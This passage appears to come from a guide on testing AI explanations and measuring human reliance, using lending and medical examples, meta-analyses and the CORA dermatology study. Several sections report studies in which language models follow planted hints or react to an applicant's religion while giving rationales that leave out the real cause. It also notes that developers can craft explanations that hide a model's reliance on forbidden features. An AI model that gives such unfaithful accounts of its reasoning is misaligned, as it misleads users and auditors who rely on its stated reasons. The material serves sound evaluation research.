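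Removing features can also make a good explanation look bad. If the bank records both missed payments and days overdue, deleting either one may not change the model's output because the other carries the same information, so the tester should also delete them together. Blanking out a field can also create a case unlike any the model was trained on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this by comparing real records that differ in at most two features.

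The test works best when the explanation makes a definite prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, misread a short piece of code. The code had a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. If the names were misleading the model, renaming the inputs should fix the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Repeated attempts matter because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Each full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

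Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent that used them predicted the effects of such edits no better than one that saw only the conversation. A vendor who says its tool looks inside the model should therefore still have to show that its explanations predict what the model does.

#### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Replacing them with random numbers erases what it has learned, so an explanation of its output should change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this into a test. The paper illustrates it with the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each weight is the output's sensitivity to the corresponding input. An explanation that reports those sensitivities must change when the weights do. For a large network, the tester randomises the layers either individually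 or cumulatively from the top down, and compares the explanations before and after.

Some popular methods fail. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights or training data. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map from layer-wise relevance propagation in which a bird is still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Such a map mostly traces the outlines in an image. On a medical scan, it would look convincing to a doctor because it follows the anatomy, but it would look the same if the network had learned no medicine.

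A second version of the test trains the model on shuffled labels, which no longer match the data, and checks that the explanations differ from those of the real model. An explanation that passes either version depends on the model but may still describe it incorrectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from an image classifier built to be interpretable changed greatly under randomisation. Both versions need access to the weights or the training process, so a hospital that buys a finished product will have to ask the vendor for the results.

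#### Checking stability

A trivial change to a case, such as €5 more income, should not produce a different set of reasons. Rewording the question is the equivalent change for a language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer under two rewordings and changed it under a third. Across all questions, the share of rewordings that left the answer unchanged ranged from 49% for OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, to 90% for Google's MedGemma.

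The reasons the models gave varied more than their answers. When Bolla and colleagues asked a model the same question ten times, the lists of key factors from two runs shared on average 3% to 13% of their combined entries, depending on the model. Some of that variation may be different wording for the same idea.

A stable explanation can still be worthless, as it would be if a bank's letters blamed every refusal on "overall credit profile". Instability can also be correct. If the model's output jumps when income rises by €5, a faithful explanation should jump too, so the tester has to record both the output and the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues note that approximate explanations tend to be least accurate near the decision boundary, so the test cases should include plenty of applicants close to the bank's threshold of 0.45.

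#### Comparing methods

Two attribution methods may give different reasons for the same refusal. The tester should check that both were applied to the same question with the same reference applicant before concluding that one of them is wrong. The Shapley values for the refused applicant changed when the reference did, and both versions were correct. If the results still differ, the tester can run the removal test on the inputs where they differ. When two inputs nearly always occur together, such as low income and a short employment history, even the removal test may not show which of them the model used. In that case, the bank should report them as a pair.

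The bank should also choose its method before seeing the results. With five methods available, it could probably explain each refusal with one that cites debt and leaves out postcode. Developers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide the model's reliance on something it should not use.

#### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects of a system that has to be explainable. Its principles can serve as a checklist.

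| Principle | What it requires | How a bank might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process | Confirm that every refusal comes with reasons |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Ask applicants to restate the reason and say what they would do about it |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output | Run the removal, randomisation and stability tests |
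| Knowledge limits | The system works only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough | Submit applicants unlike any in the training data, such as recent immigrants with no credit history, and see whether the model declines to score them |

A system can meet the first two principles with an explanation that is clear and friendly but false. Phillips and colleagues added the third, explanation accuracy, for that reason. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can correctly describe how it reached a wrong answer. Most of the methods above don't help a system meet the fourth principle, which is to recognize the limits of its knowledge. A bird classifier with an excellent saliency method could still name a species when given a photograph of an apple, and highlight the stalk. The principles set no pass mark, so the institution has to decide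 how many failures it will accept.

### How often written reasons leave out the cause

Written rationales are the hardest explanations to check by reading. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that grading the text cannot show whether the stated reasons caused the answer, so a tester has to change the input and see whether the output changes.

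In many studies, that change is a planted hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with an added line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. The other two almost never did, so their readers would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

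Reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer, do better on some measures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted six kinds of hint in 498 general and scientific questions for 12 models with publicly available weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young contrasts this with a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A hospital that shows its doctors only the final answer may therefore hide the more informative text. The rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

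Planted hints are artificial, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is B" as an instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without such hints, in responses to ordinary, naturally worded questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but still gave some unfaithful reasoning.

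Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, provide the evidence closest to a bank's situation. They had seven language models decide on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect, which in one pair was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of these applications on the grounds that the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.7 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender, and two favoured formally written applications.

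These effects are small, and some may come from unintended differences between the paired applications. But a compliance officer reading either of Claude's two rationales would have found a sensible discussion of debt. Only the comparison revealed that religion had mattered. A bank can run the same comparison on its own system by changing one detail in a few thousand past applications.

Other studies delete the facts a rationale cites. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited medical concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the passages behind each reasoning step and found that about 10% of deletions changed the answer. These figures probably overstate how often rationales cite evidence the model didn't use. A patient with meningitis may have a stiff neck, a fever and cloudy spinal fluid, and a doctor who used all three would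 keep the diagnosis if one were missing from the notes. Such overlapping evidence could also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. The questions that models get right may tend to contain more evidence than they need.

In the study's comparison between models, MedGemma and MiniMax gave the same answer to 94% of questions but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited. Two systems agreeing on a diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that either has given its real reasons for it.

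The best evidence for written rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps predict its decision in a similar one. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them about health or business, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. For instance, if a predictor was right 80% of the time without explanations, closing 25% of the gap would bring it to 85%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. An auditor may therefore learn a good deal about a model by reading a thousand of its rationales, although a single one can still mislead a doctor.

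### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models from the start and stop explaining black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complicated to understand. One of her reasons is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which.

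An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce many of those predictions from race alone. Used as an explanation, it would wrongly indicate that the first model predicts a person's rearrest because he is black. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of a similar mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use.

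Rudin also argues that people accept black boxes because they believe complicated models are more accurate, which she calls a myth for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, interpretable models performed just as well. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake.

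Rudin also suggests that accurate interpretable models should often exist, because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

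Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so comparing it with three rules supports the case against secrecy and needless length more than the case against complicated machine learning. The argument from many good models also raises a problem, because a dozen equally accurate models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons. The reason she receives then depends on which model the bank happened to pick, even if that model is easy to read.

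The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a model, not to every statement about one. The counterfactual "Without the missed payment, your result would have been 0.50" is exactly right, although it leaves most of the model undescribed. Phillips and colleagues cite Wachter and others, who argue that such counterfactuals are sufficient and also protect trade secrets. A counterfactual may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination.

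Phillips and colleagues report that several authors dispute the claim about accuracy and see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's best examples use tables of data. For images, she cites the bird classifier, which was about as accurate as the networks it came from but harder to train. She offers no comparable example for free text, and a list of three rules can't be used to draft a diagnosis from a patient's notes. She also concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, and that companies may earn less from them.

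Afroogh and colleagues accept much of her criticism but would still let people use a black box model if qualified experts had systematically checked its outputs against real results. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades on the basis of clinical testing, without fully understanding how it works. This approach is reasonable for a system that reads scans when a biopsy can later confirm its diagnoses. It is less useful in lending, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and testing gives a refused applicant no grounds for appeal.

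For credit scores and risk scores, an institution has good reason to build an interpretable model first and measure how much less accurate it is than a black box. Suppose the interpretable model gets 100 more decisions wrong in every 10,000. It is still the better choice if loan officers who can read it catch at least 100 more mistakes than they would with the black box and its explanations, without overruling more correct decisions.

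## Measuring trust and reliance in a user study

To find out whether loan officers would catch those 100 extra mistakes, a bank has to watch them decide on real applications instead of asking whether they like the explanations.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the bank already has a credit model and wants to know whether showing officers the model's reasons helps them. It collects old applications with known outcomes, which limits the test to people who received a loan. It then randomly assigns its officers to four groups.

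| Group | What officers see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | Measures how well officers decide by themselves |
| AI alone | The application and the AI's recommendation | Compared with no AI, tests whether the advice helps |
| AI with explanation | The same, plus the reasons | Compared with AI alone, tests whether the explanation adds anything |
| AI with empty explanation | The same, plus a text of similar length that gives no real reasons | Compared with the real explanation, tests whether the content matters |

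Without the AI-alone group, the bank could credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the recommendation. A bank with few officers can have each of them work under several conditions, on different applications and in random order. This takes fewer people because it compares each officer with herself.

A test can show whether officers reject wrong advice only if some of the advice is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In a preliminary laboratory test, people got a little under 70% of cases right. Simple models scored above 95%, so the researchers weakened the AI until it was right in 11 of 15 cases. A bank should test the system it means to use, but it can include a larger share of the applications that the system got wrong. If it includes too many,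 officers may notice and start ignoring the advice, which is a reason not to tell them after each case whether the advice was right.

Officers should also record an answer before they see the recommendation, so that researchers can tell whether the advice changed their minds. Participants did this in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the procedure itself affects how people treat advice. Because it may, every group that sees the AI should follow the same procedure.

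The bank should also record how long officers spend on each explanation. In the dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. They may have had little reason to read closely, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation, and quick participants were about as accurate as slow ones. But if an explanation has no effect, reading times help the bank judge whether officers found it useless or never read it.

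### Empty and bogus explanations

An empty, or "placebic", explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested such explanations in a study of 189 people learning when Americans should claim their Social Security pension. Participants practised on ten scenarios, saw the correct age after each, and then took a test without help. One group received real explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", another received empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third received none.

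In the test, people who had seen real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. Only the difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant, although people who had seen real explanations also earned a larger bonus for accuracy than either of the other groups. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were real or empty, so Shymanski and colleagues would have missed the difference if they had measured only satisfaction.

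A bogus explanation is plausible but wholly unfaithful. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) showed people old Eurovision songs and asked whether each had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a fictitious AI, half of them wrong. Some participants also saw reasons for the predictions, which ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Some of these reasons praised the singer's delivery, and nobody remarked on this, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

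On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 with the bogus explanations and −0.55 without them. Both groups adopted the AI's answer in 8% of the cases where it contradicted theirs. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire and none of the differences was significant, so the experiment is more useful as a model for a larger study than as evidence about bogus explanations.

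A hospital can show doctors false explanations for past cases, as long as it tells them afterwards which ones were false, but it can't show them to a doctor who is treating a patient.

### What people report and what they do

In several studies, including the Eurovision one, reported trust did not match behaviour. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with points for correct answers and penalties for mistakes. After five practice rounds with explanations from an AI, participants were given 20 new mushrooms. For each, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer.

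Participants handed only 35% of the decisions to the AI. They were wrong on 44.8% of the decisions they made themselves, while the AI was wrong on about 20% of those they gave it. By the end, most reported a tendency to trust the AI, although they had made most of the decisions without it. A hospital that relied on the final questionnaire would have expected people to use the AI far more than they did.

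People can also misjudge how well they understand a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences. The format of the explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. When the researchers made the program partly random, people's predictions got worse, but the program felt no less predictable. Once the analysis accounted for other factors, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

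How much people say they trust an AI partly predicts how often they follow its advice. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed it more often and used the evidence behind its claims less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports matching results, with a correlation of 0.425 between the questionnaire score and following the AI's advice. Differences in the score therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A bank can use a questionnaire to find out that its officers dislike a new tool and may avoid it, but it has to examine their decisions to find out whether they follow the right advice.

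### Measures of reliance

Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It is easy to calculate, but high agreement doesn't necessarily show that people rely on the AI. Suppose an officer and the AI are each right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82% even if the officer never sees the AI's advice.

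Switching is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers calculate it in different ways. If an officer reviews 100 applications, disagrees with the AI on 20 and switches on 10 of those, her switching rate is 10% of all decisions or 50% of disagreements. Neither figure measures whether she was right to switch.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two newer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in a 2023 paper. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

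RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the right answer / all cases with the person wrong at first and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer / all cases with the person right at first and the AI wrong

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. An officer who settles every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin will score about 50% on each. One who switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, will have a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%. In yes-or-no decisions, the two add up to about 100% for anyone who switches indiscriminately. A higher total means that the person switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

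A high total does not prove that the person can recognise bad advice. People are often less sure when they are wrong, so an officer who switches to the AI's answer whenever she feels unsure may also score well without examining the AI's reasons. The AI-alone group shows how high the total would be without an explanation.

Researchers should report RAIR and RSR separately, because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if the examples simply made people switch to the AI's answer more often.

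#### Confidence and accuracy

A person's confidence matches their accuracy if they are right in about 90% of the decisions they feel 90% sure of, 60% of those they feel 60% sure of, and so on. An officer who is 90% sure of 50 decisions and gets 35 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The bank should check each level of confidence separately, since overconfidence on hard cases and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out in the overall average.

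An explanation can make confidence a poorer match for accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models in place of human readers to judge how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Given only the forecast and the data behind it, the models were right 35.8% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5. When they also received performance figures, feature attributions and a written explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence rose to 3.92. A placebo test indicated that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. People may react differently, and a bank could test this by asking its officers to rate their confidence in each decision.

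Researchers can also compare people's behaviour with the AI's confidence. If the AI is usually right when it is confident, people should switch to its answer more often in those cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people who saw the AI's confidence switched more often than people who didn't. People who saw explanations instead switched at roughly the same rate however confident the AI was.

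### A worked example with 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and then kept or changed the original choice.

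Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The published figures are detailed enough to group the decisions by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
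| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

RAIR is 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR is 31/48, or 64.6%. The physicians therefore distinguished correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, but they rejected correct advice in 61 decisions where it would have helped and accepted wrong advice in 17 where they had initially been right.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have improved on their 82.6% accuracy by copying its every answer. If they had switched to CORA's answer exactly when it was right and they were wrong, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94.0%.

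The gain in accuracy also depended on CORA being better than the physicians. If the numbers had been reversed, with only CORA right in 48 decisions and only the physician right in 171, physicians with the same RAIR and RSR would have corrected about 31 mistakes and made about 61 new ones. A hospital that knows only that accuracy rose by 11.8 points can't predict what would happen with a weaker model or harder patients.

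#### When the citations looked convincing

Chanda and colleagues then separated the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93/121 = 76.9% | 8/23 = 34.8% |
| None supports the answer | 17/50 = 34.0% | 23/25 = 92.0% |
| All decisions | 110/171 = 64.3% | 31/48 = 64.6% |

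The overall RSR of 64.6% combines two very different situations. When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they nearly always resisted it. When they thought a citation supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions (65.2%). They gave up a wrong answer for a correct one in 76.9% of decisions, so when the citations looked convincing, they followed bad advice almost as often as good advice.

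The physicians were reasonable to take the citations seriously. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of them thought the citations supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time on the others. But relying on citations left them with little protection when a wrong answer came with a relevant-looking passage.

These figures do not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The researchers relied on physicians' ratings of the citations instead of randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive ones. Physicians gave these ratings after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own choice may have read the source more generously. The lower RSR is based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Everyone saw citations, so the study cannot show how physicians would have treated the same answers without them. Some of the improvement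 could also have come from a second look at the question.

A follow-up could randomly pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them, or are merely on the same topic, or with no sources. The on-topic sources would be the bogus explanation. This control could matter a good deal, because Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with non-experts in which even randomly selected citations raised reported trust.

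Only 48 of the 736 decisions in their study could count towards RSR, about one per physician. If CORA had been wrong on half the questions and physicians had got the same proportion of those right, about 190 decisions could have counted.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers often express an effect as a standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.52 is a difference of 5.2 points and an SMD of 0.09 is 0.9 points. Both SMDs are pooled results from many experiments in this field, so a bank planning a study could plausibly find an effect of either size.

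By convention, a study should have a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD² = 15.7 / SMD²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. An SMD of 0.52 requires about 58 people per group. An SMD of 0.09 requires about 1,940, because an effect that is about six times smaller needs about 33 times as many people.

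A hospital pilot with 20 doctors per group would have 80% power only for an SMD of about 0.89 or larger. If the true effect were 0.09, the pilot would detect it about 6% of the time. The measured difference would have to be at least 0.62, around seven times the true one, to be significant, and about one in five significant results would point in the wrong direction. A vendor that runs several such pilots and publishes only the successful one can therefore report a large benefit when the true effect is very small.

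A small pilot is still useful for finding out whether doctors open the explanations and understand the instructions, and whether they and the AI make enough mistakes to measure. The hospital shouldn't use it to decide whether explanations work.

Many decisions from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 16 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 736 decisions in the CORA study would provide about as much information as 736 / (1 + 15 × 0.1), or 294, independent ones. Chanda and colleagues allowed for this by treating all of a physician's decisions as a unit when they calculated confidence intervals.

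### Common mistakes

Some studies replace the real decision with a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output. This is a sensible way to measure understanding, as Schuff and colleagues did, but a radiologist who can predict a program's output may still accept its mistakes. According to Spillner and colleagues, a 2020 study by Buçinca and others found that results on proxy tasks did not predict results on the actual decisions.

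Studies often use lay people in place of experts because they are cheaper and easier to recruit. Lay people were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that testing lay people instead of experts can reverse the result. People who knew how to solve a problem were most accurate when they saw only the AI's solution, while people who did not know how did better with explanations. A hospital that tested its explanations on the public might therefore adopt a display that makes its specialists less accurate. Language models are even cheaper substitutes, but it is even harder to know whether their reactions match a doctor's.

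Questionnaires produce quick and usually favourable answers, so researchers can easily mistake satisfaction for success. One remedy is to test people before asking for their opinion. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding of an AI lower after taking a test on it.

The last common mistake is to test with advice that is almost always right. If the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases, anything that makes people agree with it more will probably raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came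 from the cases where the AI was right.

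## What experiments show about explanations and trust

Few experiments have enough participants to detect a small effect, so the best estimates of how explanations affect trust come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

### Pooled effects on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people classified cases, and Haag compared the share they got right. One comparison, with about 4,600 participants, was between people who saw an AI's advice with an explanation and people who had no help. The other, with about 7,700, was between people who saw the advice with an explanation and people who saw only the advice, which isolates the effect of the explanation.

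| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Against AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Against AI alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Against AI alone, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
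| Against AI alone, example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Against AI alone, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the improvement over working without help seems to come from the advice, and little from the explanation. The two main figures come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would not show exactly how much the advice contributes.

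Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. Studies at higher risk tended to report larger benefits. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. For loan officers whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate from the low-risk studies would mean a gain of half a point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This estimate may still be too high, because Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance.

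A handful of unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies that compared explained advice with advice alone. When Haag removed five of these results, the average barely changed, at 0.10, and the remaining studies mostly agreed with one another. This suggests that the near-zero average doesn't hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others.

The differences between the three types of explanation in the table were not significant (p = 0.49). Only feature attribution had a significant effect of its own, but the interval for counterfactual explanations is wide enough to include the estimate for feature attribution. Haag suggests that the same type may help with one task and hinder another, depending on whether it presents what the task requires. A counterfactual may help someone decide what to change but distract someone sorting cases quickly.

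Haag's meta-analysis did not measure trust, confidence, decision time or adoption. The studies it included also reported too little about the AI's accuracy and the validity of its explanations to show whether either mattered. It is therefore unclear from the meta-analysis whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones.

### Pooled effects on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If the correlation came from experiments with two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to an SMD of

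2 × 0.196 / √(1 − 0.196²) = 0.40,

more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy. That would fit the suspicion that explanations do more for trust than for decisions.

The comparison is only rough, because a correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Someone who already likes a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. Atf and Lewis also pooled studies on subjects as different as data governance and interface design. They say they excluded studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is easier to believe that the correlation is positive than that its reported size is accurate.

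Experiments that measured trust directly have had mixed results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained an AI's decisions, with and without a language model's written commentary. They reported more understanding and trust with the commentary. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that every format tested raised trust in a system that suggests which settings to try next. With explanations written as rules, the average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Participants also reported feeling more familiar with the system, so practice may account for part of the increase. In two other experiments, one on job applicants and one on fact-checking, explanations did not change reported trust.

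People may also base their trust on who built a tool and why, which explanations of its outputs don't cover. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. Lee and See would call this trust based on purpose.

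### Three ways an explanation can change trust

An explanation can help people check an AI's output. For example, if a doctor finds that the explanation for a program's diagnosis includes the wrong white cell count, the doctor should reject the diagnosis.

An explanation can also signal competence, whatever it contains, because someone who gives reasons seems to have thought about the problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, apply this idea to language models that display their reasoning step by step. They argue that the display makes a model seem to think, which makes deferring to it seem possible, and that people who believe it knows more than they do then have a reason to defer. The paper reports no experiment testing this argument.

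A third possibility is that an explanation makes people feel they understand, and they become comfortable enough to stop looking for mistakes. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports a statistical analysis in which increased understanding accounted for some of the increase in trust. Both measures were participants' own ratings, so the analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

The three mechanisms can operate together, but they predict different results.

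| What the explanation does | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives material for checking | People follow the advice as much or more | People follow it less | An explanation with no real content has no effect |
| Signals competence | People follow it more | People follow it more | Even an explanation that nobody can follow works |
| Creates a feeling of understanding | People follow it more | People follow it more, if the explanation is easy to read | People feel they understand the AI, but predict it no better |

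Average accuracy is a poor way to tell these mechanisms apart. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with an AI on 30 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI is right in 20 of those 30. If an explanation makes her switch to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the AI is right, it corrects two mistakes and causes one. Her accuracy rises by one point, although she is no better at judging the advice. If the explanation instead makes her switch 10 points more often when the AI is right and 10 points less often when it is wrong, her accuracy rises by three points. Had she and the AI each been right in 15 of the disagreements, the second explanation would still have added three points, but the first would have added none.

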